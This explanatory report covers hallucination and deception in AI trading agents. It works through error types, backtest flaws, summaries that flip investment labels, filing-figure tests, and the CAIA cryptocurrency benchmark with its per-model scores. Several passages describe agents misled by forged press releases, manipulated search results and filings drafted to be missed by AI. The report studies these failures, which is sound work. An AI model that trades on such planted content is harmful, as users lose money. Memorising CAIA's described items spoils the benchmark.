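# Hallucination in AI agents that trade: tests in adversarial financial markets

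## What hallucination means when an agent handles money

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue and answer text. It becomes an agent when a developer lets it call tools in a loop. The model requests a share price or a news search, reads the result, then chooses and takes its next step. A trading agent has at least one tool that buys and sells. Such agents began to appear around 2022. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found 80 studies up to September 2026 in which researchers tested a model's trades against a real or reconstructed market. Ordinary investors use trading agents too. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a figure from the American brokerage Robinhood of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026.

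Language models also produce fluent but false statements, commonly called hallucinations. In a chat, a person decides whether to act on a false statement, but a trading agent can turn one into an order within seconds. Wang and Saxena argue that markets are especially harsh for agents that hallucinate because the agent's actions are financially irreversible, other people profit from misleading it, and what one agent does immediately becomes information for the next. Some actions are harder to reverse than others. An investor who buys a share by mistake can sell it again at whatever the price is by then, but no central authority can take back a payment on a public blockchain, the shared ledger that records cryptocurrency payments.

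### The trading loop

Suppose an agent manages a $20,000 account and already holds 40 shares of Halden Pumps, an invented company. One round of its work looks like this.

1. It reads prices, news and company reports through its tools.
2. It reasons about them in text and arrives at a plan, for example to buy 20 more shares.
3. It sends an order to the broker, with the name of the share, the direction and the quantity.
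4. The broker answers that the order went through, went through in part, or failed. The agent, or the software around it, writes the result into a ledger of shares and cash.
5. The next round begins with the ledger, the agent's notes to itself and fresh prices.

A false belief can enter at each of these points. The news tool may return a forged story, or the model may misread a genuine one. While reasoning, the model may fill a gap with something only partly recalled from training. It may mistake a rejected order for a completed one. Its notes may leave out a sale. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides trading agents in much the same way, into market intelligence, strategy formulation, portfolio and ledger handling, and trade execution.

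The loop matters because errors can carry over from one round to the next. In the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that can observe its surroundings only partially, so it keeps a "belief state", an internal picture of how things stand. After each round, the agent updates this picture using the old belief state, its memory, its last action, the feedback to that action and what it now observes. It then bases its plans and orders on the updated belief state. A mistake about Halden on Monday is therefore part of the input on Tuesday, and the agent may make several sensible-looking trades based on it before anything exposes the mistake.

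### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed considerably. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Later it came to cover factual errors in general. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) speak of "plausible falsehoods" and follow the usual division into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict what the user supplied, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world.

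Liu and colleagues argue that all these usages share a structure that researchers tend to leave unstated. Each requires a reference world (what counts as true), a view (how much of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source wins when two disagree). Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their example, an article reports that a company's quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion when analysts had expected $2.3 billion. The model's summary gives the correct revenue but adds that the company exceeded expectations. With the article as the reference world, the revenue figure is true and the added claim is false. An agent that trades on the summary would probably buy the stock, even though the article gave a reason to sell.

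An agent's reference world has to include its own past. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or what the agent currently observes. Lin and colleagues sort hallucinations by the stage at which the error arises, which can be reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication with other agents.

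From here on, a hallucination is a statement or belief that the model treats as fact without support from its sources, tool results or action record. This is stricter in one respect than the definition used by Liu and colleagues, who would mark a claim as unknown if no evidence settles it. Here, such a claim counts as a hallucination if the agent treats it as settled, because the agent will then place the same order as if it had proof. A forecast stated as uncertain, such as "Halden will probably have a good quarter", is not a hallucination, even if it turns out to be wrong.

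Kalai and colleagues argue that such statements arise partly because some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them often enough. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their analysis predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Details about small companies and newly issued tokens seem to be facts of this kind, though the paper does not discuss them. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so training for high scores teaches the model to guess. They do not think hallucination is inevitable, because a system could avoid it by answering only from a fixed database and declining all other questions, though such a system would be of limited use.

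### Four errors that look alike from outside

Take the Halden agent on four different mornings.

- It writes that Halden won a large contract in March, and buys more shares. No filing, news item or tool result mentions a contract. The model has invented a fact.
- It sold all 40 shares yesterday and the ledger shows none. This morning it weighs how long to keep "the 40 shares" and decides to wait. That is a state hallucination, a false belief about the agent's own situation. Yan and colleagues recorded one, in an agent that went on counting shares it had sold the day before.
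- Somebody publishes a forged press release about an investigation into Halden's chief executive. The news tool returns it, the agent reads it accurately and sells. This agent has invented nothing. It is a deceived agent, and its mistake is misplaced trust.
- It decides to put 5 percent of the $20,000 into a share that costs $40. That is 25 shares, but it orders 250 and commits half the account. Every input was true and the calculation was wrong.

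Many papers group these together. Kalai and colleagues classify miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as an intrinsic hallucination, but note that a model gets the count right when it spells the word out letter by letter, which is how one would fix a calculation error. Lin and colleagues describe agent hallucination as an error that arises within the agent's own thinking, yet count faulty sensors and misleading tool documentation among its causes. *When Hallucination Costs Millions* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the CAIA set of questions about cryptocurrency markets, has the word in its title, although much of what it describes is models being misled by planted misinformation.

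The broad usage has some merit, because the account owner loses the same money whichever error caused the trade. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, the forged press release may or may not count as a hallucination. The agent that sold was faithful to the declared truth if that is the retrieved document, but asserted something false if it is the company's real condition. The four errors should be kept apart mainly because they need different repairs. A rule that every claim must point to a source would catch the invented contract but not the forgery, which has a source. Catching the forgery requires a provenance check (verifying who published the item) or corroboration (a second, independent source). Reading the current position from the broker before each order deals with the phantom shares, and a calculator deals with the oversized order. A single failure rate for "hallucination" does not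 show which of these repairs to build. The following sections therefore keep the four errors separate, even where the original authors did not.

Bad luck and bad decisions based on correct beliefs are also easy to confuse with hallucination. An agent might read everything about Halden accurately and then stake the whole account on it, which Liu and colleagues class as a planning error. A well-founded trade can lose money through bad luck, and a trade based on a hallucination can make money through good luck. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, which fits an agent that clicks on a button that does not exist. It fits trading less well, because Halden's price may rise on the day the agent invents a contract for Halden. An account's profit and loss alone is therefore not enough to work out how often the agent hallucinates.

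### How accurate is accurate enough

Suppose the belief behind a trade is right with probability p. If it is right the trade gains g, if it is wrong the trade loses L, and doing nothing yields zero. The average result of acting is

p × g − (1 − p) × L,

and this is above zero only if

L / g < p / (1 − p).

An agent that is right 50 percent of the time should trade only if the possible loss is smaller than the possible gain. At 75 percent accuracy the loss can be up to three times the gain, at 90 percent nine times, and at 99 percent 99 times. An agent with 90 percent accuracy that stands to make $50 on a trade should therefore decline if it could lose more than $450.

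Kalai and colleagues arrive at the same expression by considering how exams are designed. They propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, because a mistake loses t/(1−t) points, a correct answer earns one, and "I don't know" earns zero. At a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake loses nine points. They write that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm a mistake does in the world, but they consider this impractical because the harm differs with the problem, the application and the user. Trading is one of the few applications where the harm is at least directly measured in money.

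An accuracy that would be excellent in a research assistant can be far too low for an agent that handles money, even when the choice looks ordinary. Suppose an agent can save $30 in fees by routing a $10,000 exchange of tokens through an unfamiliar program on a blockchain, but loses the full amount if the program is a trap. The possible loss is about 333 times the saving, so the agent has to be more than 99.7 percent sure that the program is safe.

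The formula is useful only if p is accurate. A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to p, since training after the first stage can break the match between its confidence and its accuracy. Average accuracy on a test can also mislead, because an adversary looks for the cases in which the agent errs, and p in those cases may be far below the average. Averages also hide the risk of losing everything. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time and stakes the entire account on each of ten independent trades has about a 35 percent chance of avoiding a wipe-out, however large the possible gains. Finally, both g and L have to be measured against the result of doing nothing, since an agent that already holds shares in a falling market loses money by doing nothing.

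### Four kinds of test

Xia and colleagues sort evaluations of trading agents into benchmarks, backtests, simulations and live trading. This report sorts them similarly, into questions with a verifiable answer, historical replay, simulated markets and live trading.

Asking a model questions with known answers is the most direct way to count its false statements. The researcher may know the answer because a blockchain records it permanently, as with many of the CAIA questions, and can put the same question to many models many times. This method works well for telling an invented fact from a misreading, provided the researcher also logs which tools the model used and what they returned. It does not show whether the agent would have traded on the false answer, or with how much money. Scoring also matters, because a plain percentage of correct answers treats an honest "I don't know" the same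 as a confident error.

In a historical replay, called a backtest in finance, the agent receives past prices and news in order, as if they were live. Backtests are very useful for controlled comparisons, because a researcher can run the same month twice, once with genuine news and once with a forged story, and hold everything else equal. They are much weaker as evidence that an agent makes money. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 papers on language-model trading for six threats in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*.

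The oldest of these problems is timing, since an agent that uses the day's closing price to make a decision cannot normally also buy at that price. Another problem, model memory, is specific to language models. A model trained on text from 2025 may know how 2024 turned out, and withholding later documents does not remove what the model already absorbed. This kind of knowledge is called look-ahead. Of the 16 papers to which this problem applied, 11 disclosed nothing about it, and none covered it fully. The choice of assets can also leak information about the future. FinCon, a system of several cooperating agents, admitted only shares with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods together, so a share's inclusion depended partly on later coverage. Papers also often leave out trading costs or count only part of them. Another problem is choosing settings by their test results.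 FinMem, an agent with a layered memory, was given the risk appetite that produced the highest return during the test itself. The last problem is the limited range of market conditions tested. Among ten papers that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

These threats matter less when comparing a clean run with an attacked run, because both runs share most of them. But a model that remembers the real month may recognize a forged story as false, and the replay would then understate how easily the same agent would believe a forged story about future events.

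Past prices also don't respond to the agent's trades. In a simulated market, the participants' own orders set the price, so a researcher can see one agent's sale push the price down and trigger another agent's sale. Wang and Saxena used this approach to study hundreds of agents trading the same share. But the researcher has to decide who else trades, how large their orders are and how fast they react, and the result may depend on those choices. Xu and colleagues therefore treat simulators as evidence about market dynamics and how agents interact, not about investment performance.

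Live trading eliminates look-ahead because no training text contains next week's prices. Trading with real money also exposes the agent to actual costs, failed orders and real adversaries. But researchers can't rerun a week without a false headline to measure how much money the agent lost because of it, and planting one would be market manipulation. Most live tests are also short, which limits them more than one might expect.

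### Return, volatility, Sharpe ratio and maximum drawdown

Replays, simulations and live contests mostly use the same few performance measures. A $10,000 portfolio over four months can show how these measures work.

| Month | Return in the month | Value at the end | Fall from the highest value so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | $10,000 | |
| 1 | +10% | $11,000 | 0% |
| 2 | −5% | $10,450 | 5% |
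| 3 | −10% | $9,405 | 14.5% |
| 4 | +20% | $11,286 | 0% |

The total return is the growth from start to end, here 12.86 percent. The average monthly return is 3.75 percent.

Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, a measure of how widely they scatter around their average. The four returns lie 6.25, 8.75, 13.75 and 16.25 percentage points from their average of 3.75 percent. Squaring these distances, adding them, dividing by three (one less than the number of months) and taking the square root gives about 13.8 percent a month.

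The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility. If a savings account pays 0.25 percent a month, the portfolio's ratio is (3.75 − 0.25) / 13.8, or about 0.25 a month. Analysts usually quote the ratio per year. Under the standard assumption that months are independent, they multiply the monthly figure by the square root of twelve, which gives about 0.88. If trading costs one percentage point every month, the monthly ratio drops from 0.25 to 0.18. Costs that vary from month to month also change the volatility, so the ratio need not fall by a corresponding amount, as Xu and colleagues point out.

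Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low. The portfolio peaked at $11,000 and fell to $9,405, a drawdown of 14.5 percent. This is larger than the loss in any single month, and the final return does not show it. When an agent holds a false belief, drawdown is often more informative than the final return because it measures how far the portfolio fell before it began to recover.

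Four months of such returns provide very little evidence about skill. The uncertainty in the average is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of months. Here it is about 6.9 points, nearly twice the 3.5 points by which the portfolio beat the savings account on average. If returns kept the same average and volatility, it would take about 62 months for the average excess return to reach twice its uncertainty, a common minimum for ruling out luck.

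## Errors without an attacker: summaries of company reports that change the investment advice

An agent can misunderstand a company even when no one is trying to mislead it. Company reports are long, so developers often have one model summarize a report and another decide from the summary. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found that the deciding model reached a different view from the summary than from the full text for a quarter to a third of the documents.

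### The experiment

The researchers collected documents for the first three quarters of fiscal 2025 from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms. They gathered 300 "management's discussion and analysis" sections, the part of a quarterly report in which executives explain the results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present the results to analysts and take questions. A model was told to choose the 20 most material facts in each document, and it condensed the document into exactly 20 bullet points of one fact each. The summaries were about 4 percent as long as the originals. Four models wrote summaries in separate runs, and most of the detailed results come from GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model.

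Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, made the decisions. It read either the full text or the summary and assigned probabilities to three outcomes for the share's return over the next quarter: "bear" (below −5 percent), "neutral" (between −5 and +5 percent) and "bull" (above +5 percent). The researchers averaged three readings and took the most probable label as the decision. They counted a "flip" whenever the summary and the full text led to different labels.

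The experiment counts a move from neutral to bull as a flip. Joachim Klement's account in his newsletter, Klement on Investing, is narrower: it describes the labels as buy, hold and sell recommendations, and a flip as a change from buy to sell or the reverse. The labels are less than full recommendations, because the prompt told the deciding model to ignore the share price and estimate only how the document should change an investor's view. Flips would still matter to an agent that traded on these labels, because a move from neutral to bull would make it buy when it otherwise would not have traded.

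### How many flips come from the summary

Language models do not always give the same answer twice, so Lee and colleagues also had Gemini read the full texts again. The label changed for 11.0 percent of the quarterly reports (33 documents) and 8.8 percent of the calls (26). With summaries by GPT-5.4 mini, the label changed for 33.0 percent of the reports (99) and 23.9 percent of the calls (71). The excess over rereading is 22 percentage points for reports and 15 for calls, or roughly two-thirds of the changes with those summaries. Summaries by the other three models also produced more than twice as many changes as rereading did.

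Subtracting the two rates only roughly separates the causes, because many flips probably happen in documents where the decision was already close. If Gemini puts neutral at 46 percent and bull at 44 percent, a tiny change in emphasis is enough to reverse the order. A different answer on rereading can come from weighing the same true facts slightly differently, so it need not be a hallucination, although Klement suggests it is. But the summaries did more than reverse close decisions. On average, replacing a quarterly report with a summary moved 17.2 percentage points of probability from one label to another, compared with 7.8 points for rereading the report.

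The rereading rate of 11 percent also somewhat understates how often readings disagree, because it compares averages of several readings. Single readings of the same quarterly report disagreed about 16 percent of the time. An agent that reads each report once is closer to this figure, even without a summary.

A flip is not necessarily a mistake, because the main experiment compares the summary's label only with the full text's label, not with what the share did next. Lee and colleagues ran one test of forecasts, in a commercial product that predicts share returns, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual returns (the information coefficient). Plain summaries lowered it by about 12 percent compared with the full texts, while a more careful method of summarizing raised it by 8.3 percent. This suggests a good summary can be better than the original. But the researchers withheld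 the absolute values as confidential, so it is hard to tell whether these changes are large enough to matter.

### True summaries that mislead

Suppose Halden Pumps reports that sales rose 12 percent, and later explains that most of the rise came from a one-time order. A summary that mentions only the rise contains no false statements, but an agent that reads it may buy the shares because Halden looks like a growing company. This error is not one of the four described earlier.

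Lee and colleagues found signs that summaries of quarterly reports change investment decisions partly by leaving out context. They split each report into single facts and had a model label them as headlines (the main good or bad news), context (caveats, comparisons and other facts that affect how to read a headline) or boilerplate. Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the reports but only 9 percent in the summaries. They then added some of the missing facts back to the summaries that had flipped the decision. Adding context restored the original decision in 37 percent of cases, while adding boilerplate or random facts from the same report restored it in 16 to 19 percent. Missing context was therefore responsible for perhaps a fifth of the flips, beyond the effect of adding other text. The effect was weaker for earnings calls, at 33 percent against 19 to 27 percent. Many flips remain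 unexplained, and some may come from invented or distorted facts, which the flip rate does not separate from omissions.

GPT-5.4 mini's summary of an earnings call by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin both distorted and omitted what management said. Management described the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned American missile defense system, as fluid and impossible to quantify so far. It also warned that older programs on which it had already taken losses might have further problems. The summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. A summary by another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, kept both the uncertainty and the warning. Gemini chose "neutral" when given the full transcript or the DeepSeek summary, but "bull" when given the GPT summary.

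The choice of summarizing model matters a lot, because switching between any two of the four models changed Gemini's label for about a quarter of the documents.

Lee and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a longer prompt that told the model to keep the comparisons and caveats needed to interpret each point. The other was an agent that received two such summaries from different models, checked the source where they disagreed and chose the better-supported one.

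| What Gemini read | Flips, quarterly reports | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full text again | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| Plain 20-point summary | 33.0% | 23.9% |
| Summary with instructions to keep context | 21.3% | 22.2% |
| Better of two such summaries, checked against the source | 20.3% | 18.5% |

For the quarterly reports, the better prompt achieved nearly all of the improvement, and the checking agent avoided only three more flips out of 300. For the calls, the prompt helped little and the checking agent helped somewhat more. Even the best method left about twice as many flips as rereading. The checking agent also can't restore a fact that both summaries omit. In a smaller test of longer summaries, with up to 40 bullet points, flips remained well above the rereading rate.

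### How an omission passes to the next step

An omission passes easily from one model to the next because the deciding model sees only the summary, which gives no sign that anything is missing. An invented figure, by contrast, might clash with another figure. Lee and colleagues expect the losses from summarizing to accumulate when an agent condenses information several times, but their main experiment tests a single handover. Some secondhand evidence on longer chains comes from Thrift, who reports on the accounting site Beancount.io that models tested on FinMaster, a set of 183 financial tasks, lost 21 percentage points of accuracy in multi-step consulting tasks because errors carried over between steps.

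*Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a lost fact changes the decision, because Liu and Liu chose the fact. They wrote a risk disclosure, such as the size of a legal settlement, for each of twelve American companies and placed it in a company filing. They compared the model's probability of selling with its average probability when neutral text of the same length replaced the disclosure. In a filing of 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the disclosure raised the probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. When the model instead worked from notes on separate chunks of the filing, the notes left out the disclosure and the effect disappeared, even at this short length.

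The full text was not a reliable alternative to a summary. Liu and Liu added unrelated material to the filings, lengthening them to as much as 128,000 tokens. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the effect of the disclosure became indistinguishable from that of inserting neutral text. The same model still found the disclosure for all twelve companies at full length when asked about it directly. With more capable models, the effect persisted at greater lengths, and the largest freely downloadable model tested still showed an effect of 3.4 points at 128,000 tokens. This makes Lee and colleagues' comparison harder to interpret, because the advice could also flip when a summary brings out a fact that had little influence in the long original.

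Liu and Liu found that giving the model a short, structured restatement of the disclosure immediately before it decided, with the filing still available, raised the effect at 128,000 tokens to 8.5 points. That is much more than the 3.2 points in the short filing, and it isn't clear which effect is the right size. This remedy also requires someone to know in advance what kind of fact matters. The paper is a very preliminary draft with only twelve companies in the main experiment, but a smaller test with real disclosures in 20 complete annual reports gave a similar result.

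Some companies now draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down information that executives would rather not highlight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026).

### Misread and invented figures

Other tests directly measure how often models get figures wrong. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) hid 2,406 figures in the annual reports of 453 large American companies and asked models to work out each one from the report's tables and the neighboring sentences. Claude Sonnet 4 got 95.6 percent right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9 percent and GPT-4.1 89.2 percent. Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model, got 37.0 percent. Many of its errors were in scale, such as writing "$150" for "$150 million". Without these mistakes, its score would have been 57.7 percent.

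One hidden figure was the price a fund had paid for 90 percent of a venture that bought a shopping center for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both calculated 90 percent of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. The correct answer was $20.2 million, because a mortgage had paid for most of the building. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the size of the mortgage from a table. FAITH counts the $55.9 million answer as a hallucination, though it is closer to the calculation error in the Halden example than to an invented contract. A calculator would not have helped, because the models multiplied correctly but chose the wrong calculation.

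The paper concludes that accuracy falls as calculations become more complex, but the evidence for the best models is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped from 97.0 percent on figures it could look up to 82.6 percent on comparisons of one measure across periods or categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the comparisons. The main set contains only ten of the hardest calculations, so Claude's 20 percent failure rate on them means two mistakes. The test is probably a little too easy, because the researchers kept a figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all agreed that the report contained enough information to find it. All the models tested are now more than a year old.

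*HALC-Bench* tests whether newer models make up evidence when asked for a measure that the document does not contain. In Dilmegani's results from August 2026, accuracy was 100 percent for Claude Fable 5 working as an agent, 98.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 81.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures come from a commercial research site and cover only 204 questions, but they suggest that some recent models rarely invent a missing figure when asked for it directly.

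### Checking answers before the agent uses them

Developers can put a detector between the model that writes an answer and the agent that trades on it. The detector is usually another language model that compares the answer with the source. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests such detectors on company filings, with correct and hallucinated answers to the same questions and up to 30,000 tokens of surrounding text. Ji and colleagues found that models without special training had severe difficulty with the long filings, but that training them on PHANTOM's own examples was promising.

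High scores on this test may be misleading, because a detector could do fairly well by judging length alone. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, found that PHANTOM's hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and its correct ones 35.0. They also generated nine kinds of hallucination, including wrong names, numbers, dates and regulations. Their initial detector was right 80.2 percent of the time overall, but missed between 5.3 and 46.8 percent of the hallucinations, depending on the kind. Overall accuracy rose to 95.6 percent with a revised prompt, under which the detector decides whether an answer is hallucinated before identifying the kind. However, this detector is given the correct answer to compare with each answer it judges. A trading agent would not have the correct answer, so its detector would probably do worse.

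Even a perfect detector of this type would approve the summary that left out Halden's one-off order, because the filing supports every statement in the summary. To catch the omission, a developer has to start from the filing and check what the summary left out. One option is to ask the same questions about every filing, for example about one-off sales, debt limits and legal settlements, and to place the answers directly before the decision, as Liu and Liu did with their disclosures. This would catch only omissions the developer had thought to ask about.

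## CAIA: questions about cryptocurrency markets with verifiable answers

Dai and colleagues built the CAIA question set to measure how well language models find correct answers about cryptocurrency markets, where much of what an agent reads comes from anonymous promoters. These promoters risk little by lying and profit if readers buy, whereas executives can face legal consequences if a company filing is false. With search and blockchain tools, the best of 17 models answered 67.4 percent of the questions correctly.

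### Why cryptocurrency

Deception is unusually profitable in these markets. In a pump-and-dump scheme, a group buys an obscure token, praises it on social media and sells to the people who believe the praise. A honeypot is a token whose program lets anyone buy it but stops buyers from selling, and an agent that buys one cannot reverse the payment. Ordinary web searches return material from people running such schemes, so Dai and colleagues did not need to invent an adversary.

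The other advantage of using cryptocurrency markets is that outsiders can check the answers. A public blockchain shows the amount, addresses and time of every transfer, and nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. Anyone can therefore look up how many tokens an address held on a certain date. Tests about ordinary shares often rely on commercial databases that other researchers cannot freely inspect.

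A blockchain records transactions but not the reasons for them. A trader who sells a token back and forth between two of their own addresses creates genuine entries that look like strong demand. An agent could read those entries correctly and still wrongly conclude that many people want the token.

Dai and colleagues also write that exploits cost $30 billion in 2024, which is probably far too high. Their references include the 2025 crime report by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis estimated that hackers stole about $2.2 billion in 2024. It also initially estimated that addresses linked to crime received $40.9 billion that year, but this includes drug sales and payments to sanctioned organizations, which are not losses to exploits. The scores on CAIA do not depend on these figures.

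### From 10,000 queries to 178 questions

CAIA began as more than 10,000 queries from over 3,000 people who work with cryptocurrency. A language model discarded queries that were off topic, had no definite answer or could not be tied to a point in time. At least four specialists from a panel of 92 rated each remaining query, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. They kept the 200 highest-rated queries and removed duplicates, which left 186.

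Next, the researchers tied each question to a time or a block number. A blockchain adds transactions in numbered batches called blocks, so a block number fixes a moment exactly. The answer to "How much did this address hold at block 21,000,000?" will stay the same even if the address's balance later changes. For every question, they also recorded a sequence of tool calls that leads to the answer. They dropped eight questions whose answers they could not reproduce this way.

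| Category | Questions | What they are about |
|---|---|---|
| On-chain analysis | 77 | Transfers, balances and programs on a blockchain |
| Project discovery | 49 | Projects and the people behind them |
| Tokenomics | 23 | The supply of a token and who receives it |
| Overlap | 14 | Several categories at once |
| Trend analysis | 8 | Changes in a market over time |
| General knowledge | 7 | Stable background facts |

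The filtering makes these questions more clear-cut than the ones an agent would face in use. There may be no source yet that can settle whether a week-old token is a scam, for example, and the first filter removes questions like that. CAIA therefore tests whether a model can find an answer that exists. It is a much weaker test of whether the model notices when there is no answer, which may be the more valuable skill in an agent that can decline to trade.

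### Scores with and without tools

Each of the 17 models answered every question five times from memory and five times with 23 tools. The tools included Google and Twitter search, a Python interpreter, price data from CoinGecko, and services such as Etherscan and DefiLlama that report blockchain data. All the models ran in the same ReAct loop, writing out their reasoning before each tool call. The main score uses majority voting, which takes a model's most frequent answer in five attempts as its final answer.

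| Model | Vote, no tools | Vote, with tools | One attempt, with tools | At least one of five, with tools | Cost per question, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 67.4% | 70.2% | 77.0% | $0.115 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.6% | 62.9% | 56.2% | 72.5% | $0.007 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 13.5% | 57.3% | 59.6% | 71.9% | $1.114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.5% | 37.1% | 39.3% | 62.4% | $0.007 |
| GPT-4o | 16.9% | 30.3% | 50.0% | 55.6% | $0.091 |
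| DeepSeek R1 | 20.8% | 17.4% | 26.4% | 54.5% | $0.012 |

Without tools, the models scored between 12 and 28 percent. Random guessing is not a clear baseline for these scores because the questions are open-ended. Guessing earns 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options, but practically nothing on a question about how many tokens launched in a particular month. GPT-5 got 49 questions right without tools. Only seven of the benchmark's questions cover general knowledge, so it must have answered at least 42 specialized questions from memory.

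Tools raised the majority-vote score of every model except DeepSeek R1. They made little difference on general knowledge, which the models had already learned in training. The gain was large for on-chain and trend analysis, but these categories still had the lowest scores. Price did not predict accuracy well. GPT-OSS 120B, a freely downloadable model, beat Claude Opus 4 on the majority vote at less than a hundredth of the cost, although Opus did slightly better on single attempts. With 178 questions, a score near 67 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points, so GPT-5's lead of 4.5 points over GPT-OSS could be due to chance.

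The human comparison is much less certain. Sixteen people, a mix of university blockchain club members and junior analysts at start-ups, averaged 80 percent. They answered only about 18 questions, a 10 percent sample chosen to preserve the mix of categories. Luck in the choice of questions alone could give that average a standard error of up to 9 points, and GPT-5 scored 12.6 points lower. A fairer comparison would use GPT-5's score on the same questions. The 80 percent gives a rough idea of what a beginner in the field can do, but it doesn't reliably show that beginners outperform GPT-5.

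### Web search instead of blockchain records

Of the models' 23,463 tool calls, 55.5 percent were searches of Google (49.6 percent) or Twitter (5.9 percent). Specialized blockchain tools accounted for 35.6 percent, opening web pages for 7.4 percent and running code for 1.5 percent. Dai and colleagues call this a "tool selection catastrophe". They argue that models tend to search a web full of manipulated posts rather than blockchain records that would give them the answer directly.

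Dai and colleagues' main example is task 49, in which models must find monthly counts of new tokens on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue a token within minutes. One call to a DefiLlama tool, specifying January 2025 and "launches", returns that month's count. None of the 17 models got the task right. They typically began with a web search, which returned outdated blog posts written to rank high in search results. They then searched for the month in question and found speculation on social media. Next they searched Twitter, where they found what the researchers describe as coordinated misinformation, and they pieced together an answer from these sources. No model tried DefiLlama or Dune Analytics, another service for querying blockchain data, although the documentation described both.

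In this failure, a model could have been misled into copying a false number from Twitter, or it could have hallucinated by taking November's number from an old blog post and presenting it as January's, a claim the post did not support. The second error requires no adversary, and it is hard to see who would profit from spreading a false launch count. A developer could prevent both errors by requiring the agent to get launch counts from the database.

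The test setup may also explain why 17 models from different companies all ignored the right tool. They shared the same software loop and tool descriptions, and an unclear description could have steered them all away from it.

The tool counts don't show that misinformation caused the wrong answers. Many of the web searches were probably appropriate. A blockchain does not normally record who founded a project or which funds invested in it, and an agent may have to search for a token's address before it can look it up on the blockchain. The researchers had already recorded a correct sequence of tool calls for each question, so they could have compared the models' choices with those sequences, which would have been much more precise than using the overall share of web searches.

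Dai and colleagues attribute most of the improvement on tokenomics, project discovery and overlap questions to web search. They consider this luck, since people have less reason to manipulate information about obscure subjects. But those categories contain 86 of the 178 questions, so web search seems to have helped on nearly half the test.

The results for Twitter are equally hard to interpret. Accuracy was 40.7 percent when a model combined Twitter with other tools and 6.6 percent when it used Twitter alone. Twitter may mislead models that have no second source to check it against, or models may have relied on Twitter alone for questions they were unlikely to get right anyway.

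Another possible cause is that the models stopped searching too soon. If the tool count covers all five runs, they made only about one and a half calls per attempt, so many answers would be based on one search or none. Models that used tools more were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82, though this may be because stronger models do both.

Running the same questions with web search turned off would be a more direct test. If scores rose, the searches did more harm than good. To tell whether an agent was deceived by what it found or invented its answer, a researcher would also have to control what the search returns, as in the tests of fabricated news described later.

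### Five attempts at the same question

Five attempts per question allow two measures of success. Pass@5 counts a question as solved if at least one attempt is right, while pass^5 requires all five to be right. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can test five drafts of a program and keep the one that works. An agent that moves money usually has no such test, and it may already have sent a payment based on its first wrong answer. Dai and colleagues therefore argue that pass@k measures, such as pass@5, are misleading for financial agents.

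If a model is right with probability p on every question and its errors are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

GPT-5 answered 70.2 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. If its errors were independent across attempts, it would get at least one of five attempts right 99.8 percent of the time (pass@5) and all five right about 17 percent of the time (pass^5).

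GPT-5's actual pass@5 was 77.0 percent. It solved 137 questions in at least one of five attempts, compared with 125 on a single attempt. If the single attempt was one of those five, GPT-5 had four more tries at the 53 questions it had missed and solved only 12 of them. It failed the other 41 every time, so its failures mostly recur on the same questions. Some of those questions may be too hard for GPT-5, and some could depend on a faulty tool or have a wrong answer key.

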